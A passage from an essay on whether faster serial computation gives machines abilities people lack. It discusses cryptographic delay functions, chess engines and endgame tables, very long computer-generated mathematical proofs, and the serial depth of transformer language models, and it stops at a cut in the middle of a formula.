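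Researchers designed a function called MinRoot for this purpose. Its main step is to find the number whose fifth power leaves a given remainder when divided by a 77-digit prime. The usual method takes about 254 squarings in a row, while checking the result takes only three multiplications. MinRoot performs about a trillion of these steps, one after another. Its designers claimed that nobody could compute it more than twice as fast as the standard method, even with as many as 2¹²⁸ processors.

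In April 2023 the Ethereum Foundation invited a group of cryptographers to examine MinRoot, and they refuted the claim within three days. *Analysis of MinRoot* (Leurent, Mennink et al., 2023) explains the attack, which relies on the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots.

Suppose someone wants the cube root of 13 in arithmetic modulo 101, and has a table of the cube roots of a few small primes. The table gives 53 as the cube root of 3, since 53³ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 101. It has no entry for 13, but 13 × 2³ is 104, which also leaves a remainder of 3. So the cube root of 13 is 53 divided by 2, which in this arithmetic is 77, because 2 × 77 = 154 leaves a remainder of 53. This takes a lookup and a few short calculations rather than a long chain of squarings.

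With a 77-digit prime, very few multipliers lead to a number made up only of small primes, so millions of processors each try a different multiplier at the same time. One that succeeds looks up the roots of those primes in memory and multiplies them together. The attackers use memory in place of sequential steps, but they also need a huge number of parallel guesses.

Leurent and colleagues estimate that about 500 million processors could find each root 20 times as fast. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* that 34 million could do it 3.7 times as fast. These figures ignore communication time between processors, and neither team is sure that anyone could build such a machine. The attack speeds up only the individual roots. The trillion roots must still be computed one after another, so MinRoot loses much less of its serial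 depth than LCS35 does when someone knows the factors.

Even so, the foundation stopped recommending delay functions for Ethereum. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues point out in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that researchers have hardly studied using masses of processors to speed up a basic calculation slightly, because it is so wasteful. A function may therefore look serial partly because few people have tried to make it parallel. Besides MinRoot, a supposedly serial process that two cryptographers proposed in 2023 has failed. Peikert and Tang broke an assumption about it in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*.

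Repeated squaring has a better record, having withstood attack since 1996, and it has some theoretical support. In *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, Rotem and Segev study methods that can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare remainders but cannot look at their digits. They prove that any such method that needs fewer serial rounds than there are squarings, even with many processors and advance preparation, would also give a fast way to factor n. The restriction matters because the attack on MinRoot factored remainders into small primes, which such a method cannot do. It is still a conjecture that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut at all, and proving it would also show that P differs from NC.

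### Is squaring a form of thinking?

In The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019), Fabrot describes his task as "'just' 79 trillion times the same operations" and says the hard part was having the patience to keep it running. A natural objection is that this is calculation, not cognition, and that a machine that does more of it has no new cognitive ability.

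The objection is partly about definitions. Mental arithmetic counts as thinking when people do it, and intelligence tests include it. If someone could square 616-digit numbers mentally, we would call it an astonishing cognitive feat. But that person could also decide when squaring was useful and apply the answer to something else. Fabrot's program could do neither, and each of its trillions of intermediate remainders was useful only for computing the next one.

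A more serious difficulty is that LCS35 is an unusual problem. Rivest designed it so that solvers without the factors would find no pattern to exploit, and an answer off by one digit is as useless as a random guess. Most things people think about are full of patterns, and a rough answer is often good enough. LCS35 is strong evidence that serial speed is the only practical substitute for missing knowledge on some tasks, but it leaves open how many of the tasks that call for thought are like that. Supporting the stronger claim about new abilities would require a task that people recognise as thinking and that is as hard to shortcut as repeated squaring. Predicting what an unfamiliar program will do might sometimes be such a task.

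Humans, with their slow neurons, did the parts of this work that most people would call thinking, including finding the factoring shortcut, the faster squaring circuit and the attack on MinRoot. Each came from noticing something about the numbers. A group of minds running a million times faster might have found the attack on MinRoot in a quarter of a second instead of three days, but it would have been the same attack.

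## Chess engines and perfect endgame play

People recognise playing chess as thinking. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, and nobody now expects a person to win a match against a top program. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and its victory looks like evidence that speed can give a machine an ability that brains lack. Whether it supports the claim about serial speed depends on how many of those positions Deep Blue had to examine one after another.

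### Searching a tree of moves

A chess program can choose a move by looking ahead. It lists its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to a set depth. It then scores each final position by a rough rule, such as counting the pieces, and works backward from those scores, assuming both players choose the moves that are best for them.

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Higher scores are better for White.

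| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | skipped | skipped | at most 1 |
| C | 6 | 2 | skipped | at most 2 |

Black would answer A with the first reply, so A is worth 3. The program then turns to B, where Black's first reply limits White to 1, which is less than A is worth. It doesn't need to score the other two replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it were worse for White. C looks better than A after the first reply, but the second lowers it to 2, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and it chooses the same move as a full search would.

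This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after alpha and beta, the scores that the two players can already guarantee themselves at any point in the search. The number of positions it skips grows quickly with depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, a full search of four moves by each side ends in 30⁸, or about 656 billion, positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, alpha-beta needs to score only about 1.6 million of them.

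Alpha-beta can skip most of B and C only because it already has the score for A. Three computers that started on A, B and C at the same time would score some positions that a single computer skips. Alpha-beta therefore does less total work than a full search but has more serial depth, so it is an example of the kind of algorithm that Steven Byrnes thought evolution might have missed. But the program doesn't have to work strictly in order. Once it has a good score for one move, it can split the others among many processors, though this wastes some work. Deep Blue did this with 480 special-purpose chess chips, so much of its speed came from parallel hardware.

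### Fewer positions, better judged

A grandmaster examines at most a few positions a second. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes. A person examining one a second would need the waking hours of 24 lifetimes to get through that many. Stockfish, the strongest engine today, examines tens of millions a second on a good desktop computer and over 100 million on a large server.

Some engines play very well while examining far fewer positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 positions a second when it beat a version of Stockfish that examined about 60 million. It used a large neural network to evaluate positions and identify moves worth exploring. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly follows the most promising line of moves so far, adds a new position at the end, and uses the network's evaluation of that position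 to decide where to search next. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, typically examines tens or hundreds of thousands of positions a second, depending on its graphics chips.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the two engines' ratings in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts their results, and a gap of 208 points means that Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela. That is a clear lead, but a modest one for an engine that examines hundreds of times as many positions. (Stockfish now has a small neural network too, so it no longer relies on speed alone.)

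A high search rate can also fail to make up for poor judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a game in which Leela had a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated itself seven points ahead. A lead of three normally means a win more than 99% of the time, but Stockfish's score stayed above three for over 100 moves and the game ended in a draw. By its own evaluation, Stockfish had an advantage in every line it examined, and the lines were too short to show that it could not win, which a person who recognises a fortress can tell without examining them.

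### Working backwards from checkmate

When only a few pieces remain, a computer can do better than searching forwards by working out the correct result of every possible position in advance and storing the results in an endgame table. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* outlines the method, called retrograde analysis, which works as follows if White is trying to win.

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Label the positions in which Black is checkmated 0.
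2. Label a position 1 if White can move from it to a position labelled 0.
3. Label a position 2 if every legal move by Black leads to a position labelled 1.
4. Continue in the same way. On White's turns, one move to a labelled position is enough. On Black's turns, every move must lead to one. Stop when no position gets a new label.

For example, if White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black has only a king on c8 and is to move, the Black king can go only to b8 or d8. White's queen then gives mate on b7 or d7, so the position after either king move has the label 1 and the original has the label 2. White cannot force a win from any position still unlabelled at the end. If a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a table for fewer pieces, which it must have made first.

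The endgame of king and queen against king has only about 40,000 positions, and White can force mate within ten moves whenever it can win. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions many times, and with seven pieces, counting both kings, there are about 424 trillion. A team at Moscow State University completed the main seven-piece tables in 2012, and they took up 140 terabytes. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had finished a free set in 2018. This set needs only about 18 terabytes.

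The rounds of this process are serial, because a program can't find the positions labelled 12 until it has found those labelled 11. Within a round, the positions don't depend on one another, so any number of processors can work on them at once. The longest mate in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves by White and 548 by Black, so the labels run up to 1,097. A computer with enough memory to treat all the positions as one table would need only about 1,100 rounds. Real programs make the tables one at a time, which adds rounds, but the total is still tiny compared with the number of positions.

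Endgame tables are out of reach for people mainly because of the total work and memory they require. Labelling all 424 trillion positions at one a second would take about 280,000 waking lifetimes, although 1,100 rounds at one a second would take less than 20 minutes. A machine with slower processors could make the same tables if it had enough processors. Rivest's time-lock puzzle, by contrast, involved very little work that a large crowd could divide up. Playing from a finished table takes almost no calculation, because the program just looks up the label of each position it could move to and chooses the best one.

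### A win that strong players cannot follow

In the 549-move mate, White starts with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, a strong player who has collected records of this kind, went through it in 2014 and thought that at least 1,000 of its 1,097 moves were beyond his understanding. To him, the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves all looked equally far from a win. Black's pieces seemed, if anything, freer after 400 moves than after 200. White's king visited all but 12 of the 64 squares. The approaching win became apparent only after move 508, when Black suddenly could not avoid losing a rook for a lesser piece.

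Krabbé had reacted the same way to an earlier record, a mate in 262 moves with six pieces. He wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner, and that playing through them was like learning the meaning of life "but it's in Estonian".

This comes close to an ability that is new in the sense that people can't understand it. But the table stores only a result or a distance for each position, so it contains no explanation that people are failing to grasp. A player can check any single move by comparing it with the alternatives in the table, but no one has found a plan that makes sense of hundreds of moves together, or knows whether one exists. Guy Haworth, who catalogues endgame records, hoped that analysts might explain the longest wins by general principles, as mathematicians hope to do for machine proofs too long to read. Krabbé thought this very unlikely. These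 wins are also the most extreme among trillions of positions, so they may be harder to understand than nearly all the rest.

People have learned from less extreme parts of the tables. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling judged that a player with only a king and a knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by building a fortress. More than a century later, computers showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, a 1992 game between the grandmaster Jan Timman and Jon Speelman was interrupted at a position that might lead to this ending. Timman studied published computer analysis before play resumed, and he won. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how Peter Leko, who later played for the world championship, lay in bed in the dark as a boy working out how to win an endgame, then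 played it without a mistake against the computer the next morning.

Strong players can therefore find usable methods in some endings that computers have solved. But *A Database as a Second* also reports that the tables had hardly affected how grandmasters play. Few endings are common and simple enough to be worth such study. The longest wins have even less practical value, because a player can usually claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

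### Eight pieces

Adding an eighth piece raises the number of positions to about 38,000 trillion, some 90 times as many as for seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of tables that Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put online in 2025. It covers positions in which at least one White pawn and one Black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can reach the far side unless something is captured. Any move that isn't a capture leads to another position of this kind, so the tables can be complete without most of the other eight-piece positions. They contain only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but cover about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games. They fill 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes).

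Lichess regards the full set of 8-piece tablebases as "not on the horizon". De Man has written a program that could in principle generate the set on ordinary hardware, but he doubted that anyone would finish before the end of 2030 (posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). In the same discussion, in May 2026, Urban Koistinen estimated that a machine with 150 large disks might need about three years to find White's wins alone. De Man replied that the estimate allowed much too little time for each table.

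Nearly all of this difficulty comes from the amount of work, because the serial depth has grown much more slowly. The table below counts the moves in a win only up to the next capture, promotion or checkmate. This is fairer than counting to mate because, as ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) explains, easy moves at the start can lengthen a mate. In the 549-move record, White spends the first six moves promoting a pawn to a knight before the hard part begins.

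| Pieces | Legal positions | Longest known win |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 243 moves |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 517 moves |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 584 moves |

Going from six pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by 10,000 and the length of the longest known win by 2.4. The eight-piece record may still rise, since Bourzutschky had examined only endings without pawns. Many people had expected a win of over 1,000 moves.

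### Chess without search

Alpha-beta search and endgame tables both go through far more positions than a person could. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether strong play needs search at all. The researchers trained a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position, which gave about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The transformer learned to predict these estimates. To play, it predicts the value of every legal move and chooses the move with the highest value, without examining any replies.

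The largest version has 16 layers. If each layer takes about six serial operations, counting the summing of many inputs as one operation, as for a neuron, the network takes about 100 serial steps. That is roughly what the 100-step rule allows a brain in half a second. Yet the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training, so it can't have relied on memorising them.

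The network's rating against other programs was much lower than against people, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People and programs on Lichess mostly play among themselves, so their ratings may not be comparable. A chess master who looked at the games found occasional tactical slips, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. And people tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on, which exposes a weakness in how the network finishes games. When several moves all seem certain to win, it may switch between winning plans and never complete one, so the researchers had to let Stockfish choose among those moves. In one game against a person, a much smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five, and it might not have followed that plan on the next turn. The network also sees only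 the current board, so it can't tell when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw.

Search still improves play a great deal. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, Leela's network scored 2418 when it only judged the positions one move ahead, and 2858 when it ran 400 rounds of Monte Carlo search. The same amount of search raised AlphaZero's score from 1992 to 2470. A grandmaster who examined one position a second would get through 400 in less than seven minutes, so gains of this size don't depend on taking more steps than a person could.

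Ruoss and colleagues also ran a nearly clean test of the claim about serial speed. They trained small networks with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but different numbers of layers. The networks solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The dip at 4 layers is odd and may be an accident of training. Otherwise, serial depth helped greatly up to 8 layers and hardly at all beyond that, at least for networks of this size.

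One objection is that the network got its skill from search. Stockfish's estimates represent 24 years of computing on a single processor, and the network learned from them in 10 million updates, each starting from the result of the last. At one example a second, a person would need about 27 waking lifetimes to study as many examples as the network did. Fast hardware therefore mattered during training, but the trained network could play well in very few serial steps, much as practice lets a child recall 7 × 8 without adding. The layers may also carry out a short search of their own, even though the network has no explicit search.

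Monroe's team later built chess transformers of similar size that play better with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela project that also plays at grandmaster level without search. In a small test, BT4 used a single pass through its layers for each move and won all five games against a person rated above 2100, the level of a strong club player.

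### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a network can play well in about as many serial steps as a brain takes to recognise a picture, perhaps people could learn to recognise the same patterns. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network had developed many human chess concepts during training, although it was trained without human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a grandmaster-level transformer and could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones.

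In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to human players. They searched for patterns of activity in the network that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. They then discarded patterns that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

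Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
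| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, putting a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, let Black drive it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This gave Black an extra pawn move, but that move weakened Black's king, which made it possible for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

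Four people and about a hundred answers are too few to establish much, and Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The lesson may also simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though players at that level do so anyway. A comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the grandmasters were unlikely to see any ideas in AlphaZero that are too hard to teach.

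## Mathematical proofs too long for a person to read

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². If someone paints every positive whole number red or blue, must some triple be all one colour? The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the answer is yes. One can paint the numbers from 1 to 7,824 without making a single-coloured triple, but not the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

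A computer can check a successful painting of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that no painting works for the first 7,825 means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possibilities, a number with 2,356 digits. A cluster of 800 processor cores did this in about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. The previous record, set in 2014, was 13 gigabytes, according to CNRS News. Someone reading 25 characters a second would need more than 5,000 waking lifetimes to finish the 200-terabyte proof.

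### Learning from contradictions

Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that tries to find a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions together or to prove that none exists. Each condition, called a clause, lists alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, "3 or 4 or 5 is red" and "3 or 4 or 5 is blue". The triples up to 7,825 give 18,944 clauses. If a number belongs to only one triple, it can take whichever colour keeps that triple from being all one colour, so that triple's clauses can be removed. Removing such clauses left 14,672 clauses about 3,745 numbers.

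Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. An example about a dinner party with three possible guests shows how it works. The first four clauses below have the same form as an example in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026).

1. Ann or Ben comes.
2. Ann comes or Ben stays away.
3. Ann stays away or Ben comes.
4. Ann stays away or Ben stays away.
5. Ann or Carl comes.

The solver starts with a guess, say that Carl comes. This satisfies clause 5 but settles nothing else, so the solver also guesses that Ann stays away. Clause 1 now forces Ben to come, and clause 2 forces him to stay away. The solver traces this contradiction back and finds that it depends only on Ann's absence. It therefore adds a sixth clause, "Ann comes", and undoes both guesses, dropping the one about Carl because it played no part in the contradiction. Ann must now come, so clause 3 forces Ben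 to come and clause 4 forces him to stay away. There are no guesses left to undo, so no guest list satisfies all five original clauses.

In a larger problem, a learned clause usually rules out a combination. If painting 20 red and 48 blue leads to a contradiction, the solver records the clause "20 is blue or 48 is red" and avoids that pair of colours from then on, however it paints the other numbers. People who solve a hard Sudoku by trial and error rule out combinations in a similar way, but they can't remember millions of them.

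### Dividing the search

When only one alternative in a clause is still possible, the solver must accept it, which may leave another clause with only one alternative. Computer scientists call this process unit propagation, and solvers spend much of their time on it. In 1976 Neil Jones and William Laaser showed that it is P-complete, so it probably has no fast parallel method.

Unit propagation is P-complete because it can work out the output of an arbitrary electronic circuit, and that problem is P-complete. Clauses can describe each gate in the circuit. Suppose a gate's output C is on exactly when its inputs A and B are both on. Three clauses capture this: "A is off or B is off or C is on", "C is off or A is on" and "C is off or B is on". Given the inputs, unit propagation computes C, then the outputs of the gates that C feeds into, and so on through the circuit.

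This result concerns the worst case. In the Pythagorean problem, a chain of forced colours can have at most 3,745 links, one for each number, which a processor gets through quickly. Clause learning creates a much longer chain, because each new clause affects what the solver tries next.

Heule and colleagues got round this with a method called cube and conquer. A program picks a number and makes two copies of the problem, one with the number red and one with it blue, then divides each copy in the same way. A "cube" is the list of colour choices that defines a resulting subproblem. To pick a number, the program tries both colours, works out the consequences and measures how much each colour simplifies the problem. It prefers numbers for which both colours simplify it a lot. The first division took about 1,000 seconds on one core and produced a million subproblems, which different processors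 could solve without communicating. An average subproblem took about two minutes, including further division, and the whole search took about 35,000 hours of processor time.

Dividing the search saved work here, whereas dividing a chess search among processors wastes some. The program took 1,373 seconds to solve one subproblem by clause learning alone and 228 seconds when it divided the subproblem first. The choice of numbers mattered even more, since the search would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours with the program's standard rule for picking them.

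AI systems have begun to make improvements of this kind. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition over 70 rounds of testing. The best new solver completed 347 of the 2025 competition's problems within the time limit, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same computers. Both improvements came from better programs, with no increase in processor speed.

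Fast processors were convenient for the Pythagorean proof but not essential. With a million processors, each a thousand times slower than those in the cluster, the first division of the problem into subproblems would take about 12 days, and an average subproblem would take another day and a half.

### What a crowd could check

Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, used the same method on a question from the early twentieth century. The question is how far one can colour the whole numbers, using a given set of colours, before some sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. With two colours, a person can work out the answer in a minute. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. So 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5, so the limit is 4.

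With five colours, the limit is 160. The cluster finished the search in less than three days, using 14 years of processor time. The proof fills more than two petabytes, and would be about ten times as long as the Pythagorean proof if both were in the same format.

*Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) estimates that a mathematician who read 1,000 steps an hour would need centuries to read a proof of this kind. That estimate is much too low for Schur number five. The solvers derived about 11 trillion clauses, which would take more than a million years to read at that pace.

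A crowd could check the proof far faster than one person. Heule divided the problem into about 10 million parts, averaging about a million learned clauses each. If checking a clause takes 100 simple steps, at one a second for 16 hours a day, ten million people could each check one part in about five years. These proofs, like endgame tables, are beyond any one person mainly because of the total work, since the serial chain in an average part would fit into a human life. The same crowd could hardly speed up Rivest's time-lock puzzle. The crowd's biggest problem in checking a proof would probably be accuracy, since people make mistakes far more often than processors do.

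### A small program that checks a large proof

A solver's proof is essentially a list of the clauses it learned, ending with a contradiction. To check a clause, a second program assumes the clause is false and propagates the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Checking the Pythagorean proof took about 16,000 hours of processor time. Even after compression the proof took up 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file of cubes that anyone can use to regenerate the proof and check it.

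But the checking program might itself have a bug. A later format reduces that risk by attaching hints to each clause. In the dinner example, the line "Ann comes" has the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that Ann stays away. Clause 1 then requires Ben to come, which contradicts clause 2. Because the hints tell the checker which clauses to use, it can be small enough for people to prove, with the help of other software, that it never accepts a false proof. Heule used such a checker for Schur number five. Adding the hints took about 20 years of processor time, and checking them took about 16.

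Checking has since become faster. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that a verified checker now takes less time to check a proof than one widely used solver takes to find it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* is about having AI agents build the verified checkers.

People still have to check that the clauses express the right question, which for the Pythagorean problem means reading a 19-line program. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) makes the same point about ten formal proofs that OpenAI published. The theorem statements, which a person has to read, make up only 0.263% of the text, so a proof's length is not a great obstacle to trusting it.

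### Must a proof be surveyable?

Philosophers began arguing about such proofs long before a 200-terabyte proof existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to rule these out. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the written proof consisted of 50 pages of text and diagrams, another 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche, not including the computer's own calculations.

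The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is correct. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. People who accepted the theorem relied on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of proof to allow experimental evidence in mathematics.

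Paul Teller replied that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, but does not affect whether it is one. An argument that is too long to read may still be valid at every step. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that mathematicians had always relied on evidence of this sort. Someone who trusts a long hand calculation assumes that whoever did it was careful. Some proofs by people are also too long for most readers, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians.

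I find these replies convincing about knowledge that a theorem is true.

The physical evidence for a well-checked computer proof can be better than the evidence for a long human one. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the mathematician Oscar Lanford as saying that anyone who offers a computer proof must prove the program correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works. A verified checker meets the first requirement, and rounding doesn't arise when the checker works with logical clauses. The operating system or the chip could still fail, but other people can repeat the check on different machines. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a general-purpose proof checker accepts, which resolved most of the remaining doubts about the proof.

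None of this gives people a reason for the theorem that they can keep in mind. Heule and colleagues describe solvers' proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They did find a partial explanation of why the Pythagorean colouring fails at 7,825. If 2,520 is red, every successful painting of the first 7,824 numbers makes 5,180 and 5,865 red, and makes 625 and 7,800 blue. But

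5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone can follow this last step. The reason that those four numbers must have those colours is still buried in the search.

### When a shorter proof turns up

A proof may be long because the solver reasons in a limited way, even when the theorem is simple. For example, a chessboard with two opposite corners removed cannot be covered with dominoes. Each domino covers one white and one black square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the numbers of white and black squares differ. A solver that works clause by clause does not count colours. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that a leading solver needed over 65 million clauses to prove the covering impossible for a 20-by-20 board. Mathematicians have shown that the basic form of clause reasoning always needs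 proofs that grow exponentially with the size of the board.

Bryant and colleagues shorten proofs the way mathematicians do, by using lemmas, which are proved once and then applied in many places. In one problem about colouring a 10-by-10 board, this cut a repetitive part of the proof from 427,240 steps to 9,773. However, people had to choose the lemmas, and all three problems in the study had a regular structure. The researchers suggest that solvers might learn to find lemmas themselves.

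Other programs are designed more directly for human readers. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a tool that combined the output of two automatic provers and reduced a proof about equations from 62 steps to 20, in response to a challenge from the mathematician Terence Tao. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025) instead uses a longer kind of solver proof, because people find it easier to read than the compact formats made for proof-checking software.

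A short proof of the Pythagorean result appeared ten years after the long one, in Leng (2026), *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*. OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra found the argument, which takes a few pages. It gives red numbers the value 1 and blue numbers the value −1, then multiplies the values in each triple two at a time and adds the three products. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for a single-coloured triple and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for a mixed one, where one pair matches and two pairs don't. If every triple were mixed, the average over any collection of triples would be −1. But for a carefully chosen sequence of collections, the average approaches a sum of squares, which can't be negative. So some triple must have a single colour.

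Proving the step about squares takes advanced number theory, but specialists can read the proof and see why the theorem holds. Xiao (2026), in *Quantitative lower bound for Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers*, mentions a second new proof, by Wesley, that uses only linear algebra and counting. For ten years, nobody could read the only known proof, and people could easily have concluded that the theorem was beyond human understanding.

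Leng's argument shows that a single-coloured triple must eventually appear, but not how soon, so the exact figure of 7,825 still depends on the computer search. That number may have no short explanation. *Truth Without Comprehension* cites results in logic showing that some true statements have only long proofs within a given system. Heule and colleagues had wondered whether the general theorem, for any number of colours, had only proofs like theirs, which would grow enormously with each added colour. The new proofs rule this out for two colours, but nobody has found a proof of any length for three or more.

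## Language models that write out their reasoning

A SAT solver keeps deriving clauses until it reaches an answer, even if that takes trillions of steps. A language model that answers immediately sends the question through a fixed number of layers and then has to produce an answer, however hard the question is. Since late 2024, the leading models have usually written out their reasoning before they answer, often over thousands of words. Researchers can therefore give the same trained model more or fewer steps in a row and see what it can do, which is close to the experiment needed to test the claim about serial speed.

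### A fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates all the vectors in two stages. First, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. Then a small network processes each vector separately. A layer processes all the tokens at once, but it can't start until the layer below it has finished. After the last layer, the model outputs the next token, which completes one forward pass.

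Each layer contains several operations in sequence, so the number of layers understates the serial depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth in basic operations on one or two numbers. Its smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a number and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs at the same time, adds the products in pairs over two rounds, and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes four steps. The output needs one round of multiplying and two of adding, which takes three steps, so the whole network has a depth of 9.

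The same method gives at most 4,490 steps for one pass through the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model, because each sum over twice as many numbers needs one more round of adding in pairs.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for standard transformers:

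depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

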